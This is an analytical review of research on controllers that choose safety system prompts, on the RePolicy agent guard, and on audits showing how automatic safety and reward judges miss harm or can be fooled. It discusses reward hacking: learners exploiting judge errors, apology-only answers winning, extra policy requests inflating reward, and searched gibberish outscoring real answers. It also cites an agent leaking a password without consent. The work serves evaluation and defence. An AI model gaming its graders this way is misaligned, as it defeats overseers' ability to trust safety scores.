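In the test, the model first answered a request without a safeguard. SafeCtrl-RL then ran its loop on the same request, and the program kept the highest-scoring answer. Finally, the program removed the refined system prompt and put the request to the model again, but left that answer in the conversation. It also added an instruction to follow the same approach and tone without lowering safety or quality.

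| Model | No safeguard | SafeCtrl-RL | After removal | Share scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSheep | 0.193 | 0.910 | 0.676 | 90.5% |
| Evil-Alpaca | 0.451 | 0.990 | 0.902 | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.290 | 0.793 | 0.671 | 72.1% |
| DialoGPT | 0.287 | 0.573 | 0.524 | 60.1% |

The scores stayed well above the starting level, but the conversation already contained a good answer to the same question and an instruction to imitate it. Copying that answer word for word would have kept the full score. The result shows that the models can follow an example within a conversation. It is not evidence of a lasting change, because a user who opened a new conversation would get the unprotected model again.

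BlackSheep's score fell from 0.910 to 0.676 even with the answer in its context. An operator who ran the loop once and then relied on the conversation history would lose about a third of the improvement on that model.

Two of the table's figures for BlackSheep are inconsistent. If 90.5% of its answers scored at least 0.8, the mean would be at least 0.724 even if all the others scored zero, but the reported mean is 0.676. Either one figure is wrong or the two describe different sets of answers.

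A better test would ask related but different questions in the same conversation, then repeat the original question in a new one. It would also include runs with only the added instruction and runs with only the retained answer, to see which keeps the score high.

### How to settle whether the answers are better

Answering the main question requires graders that had no part in the loop. Researchers could take the final answers from each method, remove anything that identifies the method, shuffle the answers, and have people rate safety and usefulness separately. A second automatic judge, from a different model family, could score a much larger sample, provided the researchers had not used it for the reward or the stopping rule and had checked it against the human ratings.

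The requests should be new to the controller and should include harmless questions worded like harmful ones. Besides SafeCtrl-RL and the unprotected model, the comparison should cover raw history, random choice of recipe and plain retrying with the same maximum number of attempts. Several training runs would show how much the controller's results depend on chance.

Such a test is practical for differences that matter to an operator. About 680 answers per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of safe answers from 85% to 90%. Confirming a lead as small as 0.011 would take about 20,000 answers per method if most scores are near 0 or 1, and a lead that small would hardly justify the added complexity.

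Researchers can still rate the original answers if the team kept them, but they can no longer repeat the experiment with the original judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Google shut it down on 1 June (Google, 2026). A new run would need a different judge, which would at least test whether the results depend on the first one. In either case, the answers that the judge accepted only after several revisions deserve the closest examination. If the loop has learned to exploit the judge's errors, those answers should get lower ratings from people than the answers accepted at the first attempt, even when the judge gave both the same score.

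## Experiments: bandits that pick from a fixed set of prompts

SafeCtrl-RL writes new prompts while it is in use, so nobody can check them first. Zhang and colleagues instead gave their controller, CCLUB (Consensus Clustering LinUCB Bandit), a fixed pool of 90 system prompts. CCLUB earned more reward than the other learners in their main comparison, although a much simpler rule nearly matched it in another test. As with SafeCtrl-RL, the same judges trained the controller and measured its success. Two other systems from 2026 tie the reward to something outside the judge, one to reference answers and the other to labelled cases.

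### Similar wording, different risk

A controller that learns from past requests has to decide which of them resemble the new one. It usually does this with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts on similar topics. However, requests on similar topics can carry different risks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb", which differ by one word. If the encoder gives these two requests similar lists, good scores for a permissive prompt on cake questions will make that prompt look suitable for bomb questions too.

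CCLUB therefore adds a second list of numbers, taken from the internal state of a small guard model. This model was trained to separate safe from unsafe text, so its internal state contains signs of risk that the topic alone does not. On XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless requests with harmful ones in nearly the same words, the two lists together separated safe from unsafe requests better than the sentence encoder's list alone.

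Before learning starts, a standard clustering method sorts a set of requests into 50 groups according to the combined lists. The centre of each group is a *prototype*, and every new request is assigned to the nearest one. The controller treats all requests with the same prototype alike, so if a harmless request and a dangerous one share a prototype, no later step in the algorithm can distinguish them.

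### How prototypes share data

With 90 prompts and 50 prototypes there are 4,500 combinations, and one of the online tests ran for only 5,000 requests. A separate average for each combination would be based on about one answer, so CCLUB has to share data between prompts and between prototypes.

The controller describes each prompt $a$ by a list of features $x_a$, so that an answer written under one prompt also gives information about prompts with similar features. Zhang and colleagues built these features from pairs of answers, mostly pairs with clearly different ratings. For each pair, they encoded the written explanations behind the ratings and subtracted one encoding from the other. They then extracted the main directions in which good and bad answers differed. Each feature measures how closely the prompt's text aligns with one of these directions. For prototype $i$, the controller predicts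 usefulness as $x_a^{\top}\theta_i^{u}$ and safety as $x_a^{\top}\theta_i^{s}$, and fits the two lists of weights separately.

To share between prototypes, CCLUB keeps two networks of links, one for usefulness and one for safety. At the start, both networks link every prototype to every other. After each answer, the controller updates the weights for that prototype and compares them with those of its neighbours. It cuts the link between $i$ and $j$ in a network when

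$$\|\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j\| > \rho_i + \rho_j,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the margin of error for prototype $i$. A link counts for sharing only if it survives in both networks. Cakes and bombs might call for similar prompts as far as usefulness goes, but once their safety weights clearly differ, the link between them no longer counts.

Zhang and colleagues call this design conservative and describe it as a hard safety gate, but it restricts which data the controller pools and does not block any answer. It also starts from the less cautious assumption, because prototypes share data until there is enough evidence to separate them. Gathering that evidence takes longest for rare requests, which include some of the most dangerous kinds. Of the 6,000 requests in the experiments, only 17 concern physical harm and 26 national security. When a new kind of request appears, CCLUB creates a prototype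 for it and links it to all the others, so the first predictions for a new kind of attack come from data on other requests.

Two prototypes can also keep sharing data after the controller cuts the link between them, because it pools data from all prototypes connected by a chain of links. For example, if the prototypes for cleaning products and explosives are no longer linked to each other but are both still linked to school chemistry, all three use the same pooled data.

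### Choosing the prompt

For the pooled group, CCLUB computes an upper bound on each prompt's usefulness and on its safety, in the manner of LinUCB. It then picks the prompt with the highest

$$w\,\text{UCB}^{u}(a) + (1-w)\,\text{UCB}^{s}(a),$$

where $w$ is the operator's current weight on usefulness. Suppose a clarifying prompt has an estimated usefulness of 0.60 with a margin of 0.10, and an estimated safety of 0.90 with a margin of 0.04. Its upper bounds are 0.70 and 0.94. A strict prompt has upper bounds of 0.54 and 0.99. At $w = 0.5$ the clarifying prompt wins by 0.82 to 0.765. If the next request comes from a children's product with $w = 0.2$, the strict prompt wins by 0.900 to 0.892, and the controller needs no new data to make the switch.

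The experiments support keeping the two scores separate. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers at $w = 0.5$ and then changed the weight when using them. Controllers that had learned separate scores for usefulness and safety did better than those that had learned only the combined score, regardless of the amount of training data.

Adding the margin to the safety score is harder to defend. A barely tested prompt with an estimated safety of 0.80 and a margin of 0.20 gets an upper bound of 1.00, higher than the strict prompt's 0.99. The controller therefore tends to pick the prompts with the most uncertain safety estimates, whereas the safe exploration methods described earlier use worst-case estimates for untested actions.

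### The regret bound, term by term

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected regret after $T$ requests is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{p_{\min}\,\gamma^{2}\lambda_x}\log T \;+\; d\sqrt{MT}\,\log T.$$

The first term is the loss from learning which prototypes belong together. CCLUB starts by picking prompts at random, and in the proof each request in this phase adds a loss of up to 1. The length of the phase depends on four quantities.

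| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the first term |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Number of features that describe a prompt | Doubling it doubles the term |
| $p_{\min}$ | Share of requests that go to the rarest prototype | Halving it doubles the term |
| $\gamma$ | Smallest difference between the weights of two groups that truly differ | Halving it quadruples the term |
| $\lambda_x$ | Amount of variation among the prompts in the direction where they vary least | Halving it doubles the term |

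The second term is the cost of learning which prompts are best once the groups are known. LinUCB on its own has a regret of roughly $d\sqrt{n}\log n$ over $n$ requests. If there are $M$ true groups and each receives $T/M$ requests, the total is about

$$M \cdot d\sqrt{T/M} = d\sqrt{MT},$$

again times a logarithm. Without pooling, each of the 50 prototypes would have to learn alone, and $M$ would be 50. If the prototypes really form five groups, pooling makes this term about 3.2 times smaller. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$.

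### The experiment

The prompts had to steer Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues drew 6,000 requests at random from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The datasets label 57.8% of these requests as safe, so in this test, unlike the SafeCtrl-RL test, a controller could lose reward by refusing too much.

Several language models wrote the prompt pool, each following the same ten strategies. The paper reports ten prompts per model and 90 in all, but lists only eight models. One strategy is to check the request against a list of forbidden categories, and another is to steer a dangerous question towards history or prevention. Three more permissive strategies are to assume a professional purpose, to answer most sensitive questions with a warning attached, and to imagine a harmless setting, such as a novel, and answer within it.

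The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored usefulness, and the 8-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard scored safety. The team compared CCLUB with random choice, a greedy learner and LinUCB. The greedy learner and LinUCB each had versions that learned a single policy for all requests, a separate policy for each prototype or a separate policy for each request. The team repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds.

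The experiments treat each request on its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that many attackers spend several messages reframing the conversation before they make the harmful request. They suggest giving the controller a summary of the conversation, but did not test this.

### A simple rule comes close

In the main comparison, CCLUB earned 5.04% more cumulative reward than the best baseline, LinUCB with one policy per prototype, and 10.98% more than the best baseline without prototypes. The paper's abstract gives only the second figure, but that baseline was the greedy learner with a separate policy for every individual request. It shares nothing between requests, so it has almost nothing to learn from unless a request repeats.

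Another test varied the number of prototypes and compared CCLUB with a greedy rule that picks the prompt with the best estimate on 90% of requests and a random one on the rest. The table gives total reward over 5,000 requests. The offline gap comes from a separate test, in which the team trained each controller on logged data, froze it, and measured how far its choices fell short of the best prompt for each request.

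| Prototypes | CCLUB, total reward | Greedy, total reward | CCLUB, offline gap | Greedy, offline gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,603.7 | 2,600.1 | 0.290 | 0.312 |
| 30 | 2,609.8 | 2,608.0 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 2,623.3 | 2,619.5 | 0.270 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 2,613.6 | 2,583.5 | 0.273 | 0.319 |
| 200 | 2,598.4 | 2,570.9 | 0.274 | 0.324 |

With 50 prototypes, the setting the team chose, CCLUB's total reward is only 3.8 (0.14%) higher than the greedy rule's. The reported uncertainties are 6.4 for CCLUB and 14.0 for the greedy rule, so the difference could easily be chance. This small lead is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison. If CCLUB's total there was about the same, the "strongest baseline" earned about 2,497, far less than the greedy rule did here.

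The lead grows to just over 1% with 100 or 200 prototypes. Pooling should help most with this many prototypes, because with 200, each receives only about 25 requests.

The offline results favour CCLUB much more clearly. With 50 prototypes, its gap is 0.038 smaller, about nine times the combined uncertainty. That advantage on every request would add up to 190 over 5,000 requests, yet CCLUB finished the online test only 3.8 ahead. Perhaps it gives up reward early to explore and ends with a better policy. If so, an operator who trains the controller privately and then freezes it would benefit more than one who lets it learn on live traffic. But the paper doesn't state whether the greedy rule kept making a tenth of its choices at random in the offline test. If it did, that would explain part of the difference.

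Neither controller came close to matching the best prompt for each request, which is a very demanding standard. CCLUB gives all requests at a prototype the same prompt (at a given $w$), so it could not reach that standard even with unlimited data. If the team scored each of the 90 prompts once per request, the highest score was also partly luck.

CCLUB also assumes that usefulness and safety are linear functions of a prompt's features. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that such a simple model can be good enough. It compares bandits on an artificial film-recommendation task. When a language model supplied the rewards, LinUCB's total regret was 43.2. The best method, which queried a language model repeatedly before each choice, had a regret of 35.6, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. LinUCB also takes far less computation. However, the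 task involved films instead of system prompts, so it does not test the features that CCLUB uses.

### Ninety prompts cannot span 256 features

The theorem requires $\lambda_x$ to be above zero, which means the prompts must vary in every direction of the feature space. Zhang and colleagues list 256 features, 128 for usefulness and 128 for safety, but 90 prompts can vary in at most 90 independent directions. The prompts don't vary in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 166, so $\lambda_x$ is zero and the first term of the bound is infinite.

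A controller can still predict rewards well in this situation, because it only needs predictions for the 90 prompts it has. The trouble is in the rule for cutting links, which compares the weights in all 256 directions. The margin of error in that rule is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta) + d\log\!\big(1+\tfrac{T_i L^{2}}{\kappa d}\big)} + \sqrt{\kappa}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(A_i)}}.$$

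Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $N$ the number of prototypes, $\delta$ the accepted chance of error, $T_i$ the number of requests at prototype $i$, $L$ the greatest length of a feature list and $\kappa$ a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The denominator measures how much the controller has learned in the direction where it has the least information. If no prompt varies in some direction, the controller learns nothing about that direction and $\lambda_{\min}(A_i)$ stays at $\kappa$ however many requests arrive, so the margin is always greater than 1.

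The proof also assumes that each list of weights has length at most 1, so two lists can differ by at most 2, which is less than the sum of the two margins. Noise in the estimates changes this only in the rare cases where the paper's confidence bounds fail. With 256 features, the published rule would therefore almost never cut a link, and all 50 prototypes would keep sharing one set of data. The random phase would not end either, because it lasts until the margin falls below a threshold of at most 0.5.

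CCLUB did better than random choice, so the team must have run something other than this. They may have used fewer features, a narrower margin or a random phase of fixed length, but the paper reports none of these. The theorem does not explain the results, though they may be sound as measurements.

### Random prompts for real users

An operator could fix the mathematical problem by compressing the features to a few directions in which the prompts do vary, but the random phase would still be long. The published formula requires about 47,000 random choices, nine times the number of requests in the online test, for ten features that vary equally, 50 equally common prototypes, score noise of 0.2 and the largest difference between groups that the proof allows. This calculation uses feature vectors of length 1, $\kappa = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

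If the ten strategies are equally common in the pool, about three in ten of those choices would put a permissive prompt in front of the request, even when the request is for help with violence or fraud. Zhang and colleagues write that random exploration is unacceptable where the stakes are high. Their warm start can avoid this for the kinds of request in the logs, because the operator can generate and score answers to logged requests without sending them to anyone. But when a new kind of request arrives and CCLUB creates a prototype for it, exploration starts again for that kind, now with real users.

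### The judges that trained the controller also graded it

Every figure for CCLUB combines the two judges' scores. The paper doesn't report usefulness and safety separately for the main comparison, or the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues note that the guard's scores tend to be close to 1, while the usefulness scores are nearer the middle of the scale. A 5% rise in the combined reward could therefore come entirely from usefulness.

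The judge and the grouping are also linked, because the guard model that helps sort requests into prototypes and the one that scores safety are both versions of Qwen3Guard. If this family of models fails to recognise a new way of asking for malware, the small version will group the request with ordinary programming questions, and the large one may then score the answer as safe. The controller would receive a high score for a request that had been grouped as harmless. Grouping by the guard's internal state could also help CCLUB predict the judge's scores more than it helps predict real risk, and the reported reward would rise in either case.

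The team did avoid using either judge to build the prompt features, which draw on people's preferences and on explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2. Taking the same care with the final grading would take little work, because the pool is fixed. Ninety prompts and 500 test requests give 45,000 answers, which the team could store and score with a guard model from another family. People could then rate a sample of the answers that each controller would have sent.

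### QueryBandits and reference answers

The QueryBandits in *No One Size Fits All* choose how to rewrite factual questions, which have reference answers. The five options are to paraphrase the question, simplify it, resolve vague references, add detail or define its terms. The context is 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question needs specialist knowledge. GPT-4o rewrites the question and answers it.

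The reward blends three comparisons with the reference answer:

$$r = 0.6\,s_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{match}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{words}}.$$

The first score is a verdict of right or wrong from a judge based on GPT-4o. The second measures how similar the answer is to the reference, and the third is the share of words in the answer that also occur in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets a reward of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is equally correct, but only one of its six words is in the reference, so its reward is about 0.92 even if the first two scores are perfect. A rewrite that only shortens answers can therefore raise the reward slightly.

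The researchers checked the reward against 1,000 answers that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. In about 97% of cases, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one (an ROC-AUC of 0.973). They used the same labels to choose the three weights, which normally inflates the result, but the effect here must be small because moving the judge's weight by 0.2 in either direction changed the ROC-AUC by less than 0.5%. This is much better evidence about a reward than either SafeCtrl-RL or CCLUB offers, although it doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour one rewrite over another.

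| Method | Average accuracy over 16 test settings |
|---|---|
| Question unchanged | 0.681 |
| Best fixed rewrite | 0.682 |
| Best bandit without context | 0.756 |
| Best contextual bandit | 0.766 |

Most of the gain appears even when the bandit ignores the question, which is puzzling. Such a context-free bandit can only mix the five rewrites, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed that of the best fixed rewrite unless the rewrites' accuracies drift over time in a way it can follow. Yet on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best fixed rewrite scored 0.814 and the context-free bandit EXP3 scored 0.878. The same pattern holds in all 16 settings. The fixed rewrites and the bandits were probably tested under different conditions, so the bandits' advantage is uncertain.

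The comparison between bandits with and without context is more informative. Context adds 0.010 when the best bandits of each kind are compared, and 0.044 for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest. Even this gain may depend on how the questions are worded. On many benchmarks in their original wording, the linear contextual bandits often settled on leaving the question unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the model having memorised the benchmark. Their choices became varied only when the questions were reworded.

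Reference answers make the judge's task easier, because it only has to compare two texts. But the bandit can then learn only from requests that somebody has already answered. Live requests don't come with reference answers, and a sensitive request may have many acceptable answers, including a refusal, a clarifying question or limited help.

### RePolicy and labelled cases

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from the reward altogether. Its system is a guard that reads the record of what an AI agent did, including its tool calls and their results, and decides whether the behaviour was safe, rather than steering a model's answers. The rules depend on the situation, so the guard first picks the relevant safety policies from a library. It reads a short description of each policy, requests the full text of up to five, and then gives its verdict.

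In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a database. The agent finds the password and emails it to an outside address without asking. The guard selects the policy on external messages, which requires the user's explicit confirmation for sending credentials outside, and labels the behaviour unsafe.

Each training case comes with a correct policy and a correct verdict, so a simple program can compute the reward:

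$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{policy}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

Each part is 1 if the guard got it right and 0 otherwise. A well-formed response with the right policy and the wrong verdict scores 0.4, and one with the wrong policy and the right verdict scores 0.7. During training, the guard makes 16 attempts at each case, and the method reinforces the attempts that score higher than the others. Unlike the controllers in the earlier experiments, RePolicy changes the weights of a language model, Qwen3-4B.

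Jiang and colleagues shuffled the policies, gave them new identifiers for every case, and added irrelevant and fake policies, so the guard could not succeed by memorising that "policy 7" is usually right.

They tested the guard on 7,369 records from six benchmarks that they had not used in training. The measure was F1 for unsafe records, which combines the share of unsafe records that the guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. RePolicy averaged 88.2 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 84.2. Nearly three quarters of the records are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would average 79.8, higher than most of the 19 systems in the comparison. One benchmark, AgentHazard, contains no safe records. Without it, RePolicy averaged 85.9 and the next best system, GPT-5.4, averaged 82.3.

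Reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points to this average, after supervised training on worked examples had raised the untrained model's score from 58.5 to 87.0. Reinforcement learning improved scores on five benchmarks by an average of 3.3 points but lowered the OpenAgentSafety score from 72.2 to 62.8. Flagging everything would have scored 79.1 on that benchmark.

Supervised training could achieve so much because labels make exploration largely unnecessary. A labelled case gives the learner the right choice, so it doesn't have to try the wrong ones and give users poor answers. Labels also let the researchers count false alarms and missed dangers separately. On 500 validation cases, reinforcement learning reduced false alarms from 7.4% to 3.0% of all cases and missed dangers from 8.4% to 6.8%. CCLUB's combined reward cannot separate the two kinds of error.

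However, a learner can exploit a reward even when a program computes it from labels. RePolicy earns the policy reward if any of the policies it requests is the right one, and there is no penalty for requesting extra policies. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which it found the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%, while the average number of policies it requested rose from 1.9 to 3.2. The right policy made up about half of its requests at the start and less than a third at the end. Jiang and colleagues point out that it almost never requested the fake policies, so it was not choosing at random. But part of the apparent improvement may come from requesting more policies, and adding a small penalty for each extra one would show how much.

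The labels can also be wrong. A language model generated the training cases, and the team filtered out those whose labels the record did not support. A wrong label trains the guard to make mistakes, much as a biased judge would, but people can inspect a fixed set of labels before training. The six benchmarks also had labels from other sources, so a guard that had only learned the quirks of the training labels would have done badly on them.

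The drawback is that RePolicy does not learn from live use. It assumes that the library contains a suitable policy, and each training case is labelled with only one correct policy, although in practice several may apply or conflict. When the rules change in a way the library does not cover, somebody has to write a new policy and probably label new cases.

A prompt controller cannot use this reward directly. A program can compare the guard's verdict with a label, but the controller's choice leads to a newly written answer, and no label made in advance can show whether that answer is safe. People could still label which safeguard prompts are appropriate for a few thousand requests, and the controller could learn from those labels before deployment. This would replace the random phase and would not depend on what Qwen3Guard classifies as risky. A judge would still have to score the answers,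 because even a well-chosen prompt sometimes fails to produce a safe one.

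## Audits: how often automatic judges are wrong

Automatic judges supplied every score in the SafeCtrl-RL and CCLUB experiments. Other researchers have audited judges of the same kind by giving them texts that people had already labelled and counting the mistakes. A mistake is either a missed harm, when the judge passes a harmful text, or a false alarm, when it flags a harmless one.

### Missed harms and false alarms

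*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 100 model answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. A language model then rewrote every answer in the tone of a story. A person who had not seen the original labels gave each rewritten answer the same label as before, so a reliable judge should also have given the same verdict on both versions.

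| Judge | Missed harms | False alarms | Missed harms, story version | False alarms, story version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

These figures are rough because each harmful answer counts for two percentage points. WildGuard missed one of the 50 original harmful answers, which is compatible with a true miss rate from almost zero to about 11%.

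The same judge can also do much worse on a different test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models on about 1,200 items from six benchmarks, again half harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, compared with 4% in the earlier audit. ShieldGemma missed about half in both, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Most of Hu's items are requests or statements, not model answers, so these rates don't carry over directly to a controller's judge. An operator who reads that a guard misses 4% of harmful items also needs to know which types of harm and text the test covered.

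General-purpose models with grading instructions varied even more. On Hu's full set of about 1,400 items, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless ones but missed 54% of the harmful ones. If a judge makes mistakes at the same rates under two safeguard prompts, the difference it measures between them is

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

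With Llama-3.1-8B's error rates, the gap of 4 percentage points between the balanced prompt (94% safe) and the permissive one (90% safe) would appear as 0.3 points. A controller would need more than 100,000 ratings of each prompt to tell them apart, compared with about 350 from a perfect judge. With GPT-5.4-mini, which missed 19% of unsafe responses and flagged 10% of safe ones, it would need about 1,200.

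Hu also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy and found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. The guards did better, but on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, their confidence still differed from their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. A guard may therefore give answers a 0.95 probability of being safe when fewer than 95% of them are, and a safety gate at 0.8 may let through more harm than its threshold suggests.

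Hu could correct most of the general-purpose models' overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of each verdict by a constant. Like the sharpness $\beta$ in SafeCtrl-RL's reward, this constant can change which prompt has the higher average. Suppose one prompt's answers all score 0.97, and another's score 0.999 or 0.93 with equal chance. The first prompt has the higher average, 0.970 against 0.965. Dividing the log-odds by 3 changes the averages to 0.76 and 0.81, so the second prompt's is now higher.

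Published false-alarm rates for Qwen3Guard, the family that scored safety for CCLUB, differ by a factor of about a hundred. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version on five plainly harmless datasets, including mathematics, programming and general questions. The model flagged at most 0.07% of the texts on average, or 0.23% counting its middle label, "controversial". *Exstill* (2026), which compares Qwen3Guard with rival models from the paper's own developers, found that the same version was the best at detecting harm overall but flagged more than 19% of a set of apparently harmless items. The *Exstill* set presumably contained items that look riskier. Those are the items that matter for over-refusal, since hardly any safety prompt makes a model refuse arithmetic. Both results are for a smaller version than the one that graded CCLUB's answers.

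### Style can change the verdict

The story versions in the first audit show how a judge's bias can differ between prompts. Suppose two safeguard prompts each produce unsafe answers 10% of the time, and one of them makes the model write like a storyteller. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 28.6% of the plain answers and 19.0% of the stories, so the storytelling prompt would look almost ten percentage points safer. The classifier would rate the two prompts as equal only if the storytelling prompt produced unsafe answers 29% of the time while the other stayed at 10%.

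A controller could easily encounter this case, because one of the strategies in CCLUB's pool is to answer within a harmless setting such as a novel. The direction of the error may depend on the judge, since Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories. Eiras and colleagues did not test Qwen3Guard. They also tried deliberate additions to harmful answers that left the harm in place. One addition made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, miss every harmful answer.

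In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 judge 2,303 pairs of answers, picking the safer answer or declaring a tie. Three people also labelled each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, but every model was below 60% on questions about self-harm. Some of the disagreements may reflect unclear cases rather than mistakes by the models.

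The researchers then compared each answer with the same answer with an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Safeguard prompts often make a model more apologetic, so a controller with such a judge could come to prefer a prompt that only adds "I'm sorry" to the same dangerous answer.

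Some judges favoured the copy of a response with an apology, but Command R favoured the copy without one by 49 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore built a panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel was less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies still affected its verdicts.

### Repeating the question and rewording it

When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same comparisons twice with randomness switched off, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. These changes nearly cancelled out, moving no model's overall win rate by more than 0.6 points. An operator who tests a judge only by repeating comparisons would conclude that it is very reliable, although an apology can shift the same win rates by 15 points.

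Rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts much more than rerunning it with the same instructions. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of one grading instruction, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

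However, most of this result comes from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4 points. The wording seems to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which version is best.

An operator might want to change the definition of harm, for example to apply a stricter standard in a product for children. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether judges follow such changes. It gave 13 judges, three of them built for safety, policies that departed from the usual idea of harm, such as one that allowed sexual content. The judges mostly kept applying their default standard of harm. They were better at using new facts. Explaining recent slang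 and events in the requests raised their average F1 score by 0.06.

This makes it harder for an operator to adapt a controller to different products. If the judge still applies its built-in standard, the controller will learn to choose prompts that meet that standard rather than the operator's.

### What quality judges reward

Usefulness is harder to define than harm, and the judges that score it have other weaknesses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which reward models scored overly long answers higher regardless of quality. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that prompted judges weight formatting, politeness and apparent completeness above factual correctness. Length may matter less when judges assess safety. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparisons between models, longer wording with the same meaning changed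 win rates by less than 2.5 points.

Judges may also prefer answers from models in their own family. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant mention earlier evidence of this bias but do not measure it. The bias should matter less to a prompt controller than to someone comparing models, because all the controller's answers come from the same model and the preference is probably similar for every prompt.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that nearly empty answers could fool a range of judges into marking them as correct. The paper also introduces judges that resisted these answers and still agreed well with human labels, so this particular weakness can be fixed.

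The gibberish study found a more extreme failure in Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of reward models that scored usefulness for CCLUB. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, but gave averages of 33.6 and 43.8 to two sets of meaningless text that the researchers found by searching for high scores. In the higher-scoring set, all 800 texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

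Randomly generated nonsense, by contrast, averaged −3.4, so an auditor who tried only random text would have concluded that the scoring model recognises gibberish. A fixed pool of readable prompts is unlikely to make a language model produce the particular nonsense that scores well, but the result shows that a top benchmark rank is weak evidence of how well a model will score the answers a search might find.

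### Good agreement can hide bad choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a large set of answers. The correlation can be misleading even if the answers are representative. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one.

| Question | Answer | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
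| Hard | A | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hard | B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The correlation is 0.97, yet the judge scores the worse answer higher on both questions. Its scores reflect which question is easier, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 requests with four answers each. Three came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger model. GPT-5 scored every answer separately. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Landesberg then let GPT-5 choose the best answer and calculated

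$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{value of judge's choice} - \text{value of random choice}}{\text{value of best choice} - \text{value of random choice}}.$$

The judge achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, a measure called recovery. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One reason for these weak results is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same request the same score in about two thirds of comparisons.

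Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. A benchmark with many obviously bad answers can therefore greatly overstate how well a judge will compare the carefully written prompts in a controller's pool.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the model that judged SafeCtrl-RL, had an overall correlation of 0.47 and a recovery of 23.8%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 0.87 and 69.4%. The reference scores came with an earlier dataset, and Landesberg does not say that people assigned them. If a model similar to GPT-5.2 assigned them, that similarity may explain part of GPT-5.2's lead.

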